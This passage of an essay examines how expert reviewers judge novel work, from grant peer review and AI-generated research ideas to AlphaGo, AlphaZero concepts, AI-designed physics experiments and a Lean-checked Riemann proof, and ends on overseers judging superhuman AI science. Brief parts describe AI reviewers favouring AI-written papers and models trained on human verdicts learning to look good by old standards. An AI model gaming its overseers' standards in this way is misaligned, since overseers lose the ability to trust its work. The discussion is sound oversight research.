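The best experiment on novelty took place in a real competition for medical research grants. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with an American medical school that had invited short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of its researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

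A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard medical index, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal was from a reviewer's expertise by comparing its terms with those attached to the reviewer's own publications. They measured novelty as the fraction of all possible pairs of a proposal's terms (12 terms make 66 pairs) that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

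Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random and found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. For the same proposal, the most distant reviewer would give a score about 0.9 points higher than the closest one. Because the assignment was random, distance must have caused the difference. They suggest that close experts see more of a proposal's flaws, while everyone can see its attractions.

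The most novel proposals also received lower scores. A linear fit puts them about 2.7 points below the least novel, but the relationship wasn't really linear. Scores rose with novelty at first, and it was mainly the most novel fifth that scored lower. This comparison is weaker than the one for distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the length and the author's publication record, among other things, but they accept that very novel proposals may have been worse on average, and nobody followed the projects to find out whether they were.

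Reviewers penalized novelty about equally whether their own work was close to the proposal or distant from it. This counts against the popular explanation that reviewers were protecting their own theories, since they should then have been hardest on novel proposals close to their work.

Distant reviewers are kinder, but that does not make them better reviewers. Suppose close reviewers give good proposals 7 and bad ones 3, while distant reviewers give them 7 and 6. The close reviewers are harsher on average but much better at telling good proposals from bad. A funder can correct for harshness by subtracting each reviewer's average score, but cannot recover distinctions that a reviewer never made. Boudreau and colleagues found some signs that close reviewers were more discerning about the strongest proposals, but could not confirm this because they did not know which proposals were good.

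In a non-randomised study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. As Boudreau and colleagues describe the study, committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' research, and their decisions on those proposals also more closely matched later citations, a rough measure of quality.

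The two studies found bias in opposite directions, since Li's reviewers favoured work close to their own. The difference may be because the NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing insiders with impartial outsiders might lower the quality of funded research.

### Journals that accept more novel papers

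Studies of journals have found no penalty for novelty. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), Jared Wadley's account for the University of Michigan, reports that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. It also reports that reviewers didn't disagree more about novel papers.

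An earlier version, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, covered two life sciences journals and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references. At the leading journal, manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 18.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. The middle-ranking journal showed no preference. The leading journal's preference seems to come mostly from its editors. Teplitskiy and Peng (2020), in *Does peer review stifle innovation?*, found that reviewers were neutral and that the editors selected for novelty at each stage.

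This is good evidence that peer review is not hostile to novelty as such. But journals receive only projects that somebody funded, completed and thought worth submitting, and a finished paper has results to support its unusual idea, whereas Boudreau's reviewers had only a proposal. Wadley adds that the journals favoured novel research that was well situated in the existing literature, which work from a new framework may not be. *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) describes evidence from 700,000 publications that more novel papers take longer to get through review even when journals accept them, and readers are often slow to cite them afterwards.

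### Research ideas from AI, before and after testing

Reviewers don't seem to distrust everything unusual. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si and colleagues, researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text, rated ideas without knowing which came from people and which from AI. On a ten-point scale for novelty, AI ideas averaged about 5.6 and human ideas about 4.8. Reviewers also found the AI ideas more exciting. They rated them slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been chance.

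Blinding may have been imperfect in studies like *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), where four reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human ones. Not all of the reviewers had good reasons for their guesses, and one guessed "AI" because they had already labeled two proposals as human.

A high score for an untested idea is only a prediction. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how accurate such predictions were. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and then wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

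| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished behind the human ideas. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was too large to be due to chance.

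Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed weak performance, high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods. Some AI ideas had also included ambitious tests. In six of them, people such as native speakers were supposed to judge the output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of AI ideas still fell more than those of human ideas.

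The fall in novelty scores is odd, because testing an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps a full paper made it easier for reviewers to recognise similar earlier work. Or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of the rest of the work, much as unwelcome results lowered Mahoney's reviewers' opinion of the methods.

The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is poor evidence about what current systems can propose, but it is more useful as evidence about reviewers. Scores given before the ideas were tested were mostly only weakly related to scores given afterwards. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, and the reviewers knew that field well, so they had every concept they needed and lacked only the results. They also erred by accepting ideas they should have rejected, whereas geologists wrongly rejected Wegener's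 theory.

Reviewers may also reward AI-assisted work for being familiar. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes a study of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF). Proposals with more signs of AI help were more similar to recently funded work and more likely to win NIH grants, but not NSF grants. The researchers could only speculate about why human reviewers preferred such proposals. Clearer writing would explain the preference just as well as a taste for conventional ideas.

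### AI reviewers

Whether AI reviewers favour conventional work depends on the system and on how the researcher asks the question. The clearest evidence that they do is Diogo Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, described in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was not. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Shin and colleagues, in which AI reviewers focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than human experts did.

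Some AI reviewers call work novel more often than human reviewers do, and others less often. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, examined reviewers' claims about whether a paper was new. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of these claims. One AI system, SEA, did so in 83%, and another, DeepReview, in 41%. Some reviewers may be generous partly because praise is easier to defend. A reviewer can support a claim that work is new by searching and finding nothing similar, but has to find the earlier paper to support a claim that it isn't.

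The wording of the request also causes problems. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), which examines how unstable AI judgments of novelty are, includes some prompts that ask which of two ideas is novel and others that ask which one conference reviewers judged to be novel. These questions can have different answers because the reviewers may have been wrong.

AI reviewers also seem to favor work that AI helped produce. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers all gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to matching human ones. Two people then compared the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, and preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI paper in 33%. Those pairs were extreme cases, so the figures don't apply to the average paper. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a similar but milder pattern in research proposals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a high average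 score to 42% of proposals that people wrote with AI, compared with 24% of those that people wrote together. It also rated the AI-assisted proposals as more broadly applicable, while a human panel rated them as less so.

An AI reviewer with these habits could undervalue an original human idea and overvalue a routine one from another AI system. Matching the reviewer more closely to human ratings would help only while those ratings stayed good. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that if developers tune a system to ratings from one moment, the improvements may vanish when standards change.

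### Work that needs new concepts

None of these experiments asked reviewers to judge work in a framework that was new to them. Boudreau's group had Kuhn in mind, and an early version of their paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), describes novel projects as ones that deviate from existing paradigms. But their measure could not detect a new concept, because every term came from an existing medical index, where a new concept would have no entry. A proposal could count as novel only by combining established terms in a new way.

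The comparison of close and distant reviewers comes closest to testing the effect of missing concepts, because distant reviewers knew less about the subject. They gave higher scores. If this carried over to new frameworks, the main danger would be that overseers approve work they can't properly check. I doubt it carries over completely, because Boudreau's distant reviewers were still distinguished medical researchers reading about medicine, and could recognise a sensible proposal. When the young Kuhn read Aristotle on motion without the right concept, all of it seemed like nonsense to him.

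A direct test would be to teach an unfamiliar framework to half of a group of reviewers, then ask all of them to judge sound and unsound work in it. If the taught reviewers accepted more of the sound work and less of the unsound work than the untaught reviewers did, the untaught reviewers must have lacked the concepts. If the taught reviewers accepted more of both, the teaching had only made the framework seem more respectable. If they could explain the sound work correctly but still rejected it, the obstacle would be their standards.

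The experimenters would need a framework in which they knew the right answers and the reviewers didn't. They could invent a simulated world with its own laws, or use a forgotten episode from the history of science. Teaching reviewers the framework would probably take the most time. The experts in Si and colleagues' second study spent an average of 52 minutes on each review, and physics students need far longer than that to learn what Newton meant by "force".

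## How experts have judged unfamiliar results from AI in games, physics and mathematics

Testing how well people judge unfamiliar work requires a way to find the right answer without relying on their judgment. AI systems have produced work in three fields where this is possible. In Go and chess, the check is the result of the game. In parts of physics it is a simulation or a laboratory experiment, and in mathematics it is a proof.

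### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned Go by studying human games and then playing against itself. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, says AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that one of them, Michael Redmond, thought somebody had relayed it wrongly. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

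Redmond's first reaction was sensible, since most moves that good players almost never make are bad. But he soon changed his mind. A researcher who had worked on AlphaGo told the University of Toronto that Redmond thought the move could revolutionize how people understand Go. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

Hassabis calls the move decisive. The researcher was more careful, and said it is generally hard to tell which moves decide a game of Go. A win is good evidence that the winner is strong, but weaker evidence that any one move was good. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, which made it hard to keep dismissing its odd moves as blunders.

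Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move, which AlphaGo had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Go professionals named the move "God's Touch".

Chess players had a similar shock in 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the second game it built an advantage and then patiently denied Kasparov any counterplay. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Kasparov was so astonished that he accused IBM of cheating, and kept up the accusation for nearly twenty years. Redmond and Kasparov both suspected human interference before accepting that the program had simply played well.

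By 2017, there was overwhelming evidence that AlphaGo played Go better than the best humans. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, lost 3–0 to a newer version of the program that year and said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" about the game.

### What players learned afterwards

Go programs soon became so strong that no human could test them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, while no human has passed 3,900. These are Elo ratings, in which a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score on average

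1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. A gap of 1,285 points means that the best human should win about one game in 1,600.

Human Go players have improved by studying AI programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one such program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of the professionals' decisions stayed about level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones, but afterwards novelty was associated with better play.

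The timing suggests that seeing AlphaGo win was not enough to improve professionals' play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which players' decisions began to improve when a strong program became freely available in early 2017. They improved by over half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in under two years, and younger players gained much more than older ones. Korean players who were in the army and had no access to the program did not improve significantly, although they presumably knew about AlphaGo's victories too. Professionals learned from the match that some of their standards were wrong, but with a program on their own computers they could try any position and see how it would play, which is closer to how Kuhn thought people learn new concepts.

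Some of the improvement may be imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that the share of human moves that match a program's choices has risen steeply since 2017, and suggests that people copy the program and pass its moves on. Shin and colleagues also used a program to assess the quality of moves, so a player who memorised its moves would score well without understanding them. This measure is safe in Go because the program would beat anyone who disagreed with it. A scientist who came to agree with an AI system would need other evidence that the system was right.

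### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules alone. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and then teach them to people.

AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated concepts as patterns in these numbers, and searched for patterns that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games, and if examples of it helped another AI system find the right moves.

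The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

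Four leading grandmasters, world champions among them, took part in the test. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
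|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, the second set may have been easier, and there was no control group that practised without seeing the solutions. The grandmasters might also have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong. The wording changed from results that "show" an improvement in the 2023 version to results that "suggest" one in the journal version.

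In their comments, the grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas clever but also "not natural". One plan involved advancing a pawn in front of White's own king, which chess players learn not to do. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies when they had to decide. If so, learning the new concept was not enough to change the standards the players used to choose a move.

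### Experiments designed by computer

The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that design experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026) say in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that these programs have found set-ups that no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have built many of them. Some of these set-ups produce complicated kinds of quantum entanglement, in which the properties of separate particles are linked more closely than classical physics allows.

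Gravitational-wave detectors look for the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the two halves along arms several kilometres long and compare them when they return. A passing wave changes the relative length of the arms by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Physicists must choose an arrangement of mirrors, lasers and other parts that can separate this signal from the noise, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous.

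*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) made the search manageable by replacing a choice between separate designs with settings that could be adjusted continuously. For example, a mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, so a program that gradually changes how much each mirror reflects can add or remove mirrors without trying every combination. The search produced 50 designs that outperformed existing ones in simulation. The researchers published them all in the online Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo.

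Physicists can accept such a design before they understand it. The simulator uses physics they already trust, so if it predicts a stronger signal or less noise, they only need to check whether the simulator is right. They can test a design that fits on a laboratory table by building it. They will not build 50 detectors with arms kilometres long, so the case for those designs depends mostly on the simulator. If the simulator has a mistake that makes a bad design look good, a program that tries a great many designs is quite likely to find that design.

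Krenn and Champion say it usually takes weeks to work out the physics behind one of the programs' solutions. One success, in 2017, was a new way to entangle photons. Two crystals can each emit a pair of photons, and the design overlaps the light paths so that it is impossible to tell which crystal a pair came from.

To speed this up, Krenn borrowed a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can see roughly what a theory implies about it without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's group then wrote a program called Theseus, introduced in 2021, which draws each experiment as a simple graph and removes every part that isn't needed. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling particles that each have two possible states, the researchers at once saw why the solution worked, which let them extend it to particles with more states.

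Krenn and Champion argue that whenever a machine solves a problem that people can't, its solution must contain new ideas people can learn from. That seems too strong, because a program might succeed just by trying more combinations than anyone has time to try. But the extension to more states is good evidence that at least one solution contained such an idea.

None of these designs required physicists to give up a theory. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* lists three conditions for the method: a huge number of possibilities, a fast and reliable simulator, and a clear measure of success. In Kuhn's terms, these are conditions for solving puzzles inside a paradigm. The simulator would become unreliable if a new framework changed the laws of physics, and the measure of success would be wrong if the framework changed what physicists want from a detector.

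### When the experts' answers were wrong

Physicists have also tested AI on theoretical calculations by comparing its answers with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid mechanics to quantum gravity. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. Each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess.

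OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers all matched the corrected ones.

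These false rejections came from mistakes that very well-qualified experts made, as people do in long calculations, and not from unfamiliar concepts. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result.

Such mistakes matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4 of 100 problems, and two wrong answers to the same problem are never the same.

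| | AI system that is right half the time | AI system that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, marked wrong | 50 | 2 |
| Right answers, marked wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Share of "wrong" answers that are right | 4% | 67% |

When the weaker system's answer disagrees with the answer key, a grader can safely assume that the system is wrong, but this assumption is usually mistaken for the stronger system, even though the key is no worse. Overseers who formed their habits on the weaker system may not notice the change. Astra's case is probably not unusual, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found broken evaluations when they re-graded leading physics tests.

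Chandra and colleagues caught the errors because Astra disagreed with the answer key. If an expert and an AI system had made the same mistake, the answer would have been marked correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it again. Chandra and colleagues also graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, points out that a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. It found that some of AI systems' remaining failures came from missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as slips in algebra.

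### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians usually can't judge a result by comparing numbers, so they have to check the argument. Checking can fail badly when few of them know the concepts the argument uses. The best-known recent example is the work of a human mathematician.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, and how large *c* can be compared with the product of the different prime numbers that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. The product is usually larger than *c*. For 5 + 7 = 12, it is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Sometimes it is smaller, as for 3 + 125 = 128, where it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that *c* seldom exceeds the product by much. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, *c* is larger than the product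 raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

Anyone who has studied some number theory can follow the statement of the abc conjecture, but Mochizuki's claimed proof uses a theory he developed over many years, largely alone. Most specialists who tried to read it gave up. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German experts in related fields, spent several days in Kyoto discussing it with him and concluded that there was no proof. Mochizuki's theory treats many copies of the same mathematical objects as distinct. Scholze and Stix argued that treating the copies as the same loses nothing, and that a crucial inequality then no longer gives the result Mochizuki needs.

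Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood, and that their simplification removed what made the proof work. His reply resembles Kuhn's claim that something is lost when a critic translates a new theory into old concepts. That may be true of some theories, but someone with a faulty proof might also sincerely believe it. Mathematicians who had not learned the theory could not tell whether Mochizuki was right or mistaken. Most of them trusted Scholze and Stix, who had identified a particular step and explained why it failed. A small group who had studied the theory closely sided with Mochizuki, and in 2021 a journal published by his own institute printed the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision.

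In 2025 Mochizuki himself proposed translating the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A full proof of the conjecture in Lean would end the argument, because the conjecture can be stated without any of the disputed concepts. Failure would settle much less, since whoever translates Mochizuki's papers has to interpret them, and he could say they had done so wrongly, as he said of Scholze and Stix.

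### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1 is

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all its other zeros have a real part of ½, which would imply that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

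On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 23 years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had argued for years about Mochizuki's proof, which is far shorter.

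The speed was possible because nobody had to follow the ideas. Lean expands a proof into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each one follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. These checks don't depend on what the zeta function is for or whether an argument looks promising, so a strange proof is no harder to check than a familiar one of the same length. The kernel is also simple enough for other people to write their own versions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour.

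A file can compile without errors and still prove nothing of interest, for example if its author has added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean and Mathlib communities therefore listed four things that had to be true:

- The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
- Alpöge's files compile, which dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem the files prove is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
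- The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

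This method is becoming common for major results. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major role in two projects on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in September. With this method, the person presenting a proof also need not be an authority. Chandra and colleagues mention that people with no formal expertise in mathematics have prompted AI systems to solve open problems.

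### Whether the statement is the right one

Only the first of the four conditions depended on human judgement of the mathematics, and such a statement is easy to get wrong. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns zero to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If someone defined the zeta function by the sum above for every *s*, it would be zero wherever the real part of *s* is 1 or less, and the hypothesis would be false. Someone who noticed the problem might restrict the claim to values of *s* for which the sum converges. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the claim would be true but worthless, and a kernel would accept a short proof of it.

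Mathlib's definition avoids both mistakes. The formal statement is that if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. It has to exclude 1 because the library gives the function an arbitrary value there.

It also helped that the statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of a general project on such functions. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument, and experts had already examined it. An overseer can take the same precaution by having people write down what a result must show before an AI system starts work on it.

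The precaution works only if people can state the goal in concepts they already have. The Riemann hypothesis is a nineteenth-century question, so experts could judge the statement without learning any new ideas from the proof. The statement had the same role as Perrin's measurements in the dispute about atoms. If an AI system proved a theorem about objects it had defined itself, a proof checker would confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions, but people would still have to learn the new concepts to find out what the theorem was about.

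### Whether anyone understands it

People may not understand a proof even when it is correct. With the help of several AI systems, Rubinstein began writing a guide to the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. The second version, dated two days after the announcement, was 265 pages long. It reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen others stated in classical terms, none of which it proved outright. The Lean files have no such gap, so at that point computers had checked the whole argument but the human-readable account was incomplete. A formal version of only about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, which should make the proof easier to explain.

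Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration on this problem, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI systems can now solve major open problems, but argued that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists feared that companies rushing to announce solutions would skip this work, and that a large number of true-or-false verdicts would do mathematics more harm than good.

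Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas about what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed before. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that rely on computers, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages by many people and is too long for any one of them to absorb fully. It may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

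This resembles how physicists eventually stopped demanding a mechanism for gravity. But Newton's critics used their standard to reject his theory, whereas the medallists don't deny that the AI proofs are correct. They also didn't invent their standard to keep machines out, since the mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026).

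Nguyen's examples also support the medallists more than he allows. If a village of mathematicians is needed, someone has to do the slow work of interpretation, and the medallists worry that nobody will. Krenn's experience also supports them, since his group could extend its results only after finding a way to understand them. De Regt's criterion would give a rough test of whether mathematicians understand the Riemann proof. They do if they can say, without running Lean, which related problems its method should solve and where it should fail.

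It is harder to test whether a result is interesting. For the SciMuse project, Krenn asked more than a hundred research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated ideas. The group leaders rated over 4,000, but Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that AI agents lack physicists' taste in problems, and that agents asked for new problems dwell on details a human might find dull, though they acknowledge that they have not measured this. The agents may well have poor taste, but people trained on older questions might say the same of an agent with good taste, and they can't use a simulator or a proof checker to find out which is true.

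## Whether overseers would judge superhuman science by outdated standards

When no game result, simulator or proof checker can show whether research is good, somebody has to judge it. The worry about the people who do this for AI systems goes as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems, and choose between them, partly by having people judge their work.
2. The best scientific work will sometimes need concepts and standards that nobody has yet.
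3. People judge work by the concepts and standards they already have.
4. They will therefore reject some of the best work, and training on their verdicts will teach AI systems to produce what looks good by the old standards.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to show how expert judgment can become outdated. In 1970 a researcher could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves, and the method would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s the moves grandmasters chose weren't always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. This did no harm in chess, because programs can play each other, but medicine has no such contest. If an AI system correctly recommended a drug that doctors believed was wrong for a patient, the doctors would give the system a low grade and the patient would never take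 the drug.

In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) similarly expects that theories from future systems may look "implausible, unintelligible, or hallucinatory" to scientists even when they contain real insight. Mendel's laws of inheritance had a somewhat similar reception.

Carter's broader worry is what he calls the legibility problem. AI systems may express their findings in concepts that suit other AI systems, and may produce so many findings that nobody can sort them and the good ones go unused. This is separate from the problem of seeing what happens inside a neural network, because people might be able to inspect every part of a system and still not understand what it had discovered.

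### Who judges, and by what standards

A lot of AI training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a proof. Judgment matters a great deal in research that has no such test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Developers can train a system directly on judges' scores, and even if they don't, they have to tell good output from bad to improve the system by trial and error.

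Human standards would still shape the judging of research even if people were taken out of the process. Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that a fully automated "AI scientist" has to rate its own ideas, and about the only measure available is how well they fit existing science. The system might check whether an idea passes a simulated peer review or agrees with established results. A new conceptual framework would probably do badly on both checks.

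Human graders often openly use existing standards. The research group Epoch AI gives AI models tasks from its own work, and its staff grade the output against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean the group could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the best models averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

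This standard is sensible while models fall short of it. But a scale that stops at 100% can't distinguish a system that equals Epoch's staff from one that far surpasses them. A good project might also lose marks because no employee would have designed it.

### Whether AI will need new concepts

The evidence that AI research will go beyond our existing concepts is weaker. Jedlička wrote in August 2026 that AI systems had made no paradigm-changing discovery. Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that problem dates from 1859, so the proof is weak evidence about whether AI systems will develop new frameworks.

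Djajadikerta suspects that current methods make this unlikely, because most systems learn to predict data that people have already sorted into categories. In 1849 William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they fell with height above the Thames. He blamed bad air collecting in low places, but the cause was contaminated water. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have found a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything about microbes. More recently, a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits accurately without forming any representation of gravity.

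If Djajadikerta is right, overseers may have few new paradigms to reject. Carter is more confident that new paradigms will come. A scientific system could change the concepts people use to describe the world, whereas a chess program can't change how the pieces move. His example of AI systems developing their own conventions is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents stopped using English. He admits that Moltbook is much closer to slop than to science, and a private code isn't a new concept, since a message in code can be ordinary. The chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero are better evidence. So is the history of science, if we assume that the best future work will introduce new concepts as the best past work did.

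### Carlsmith's reply

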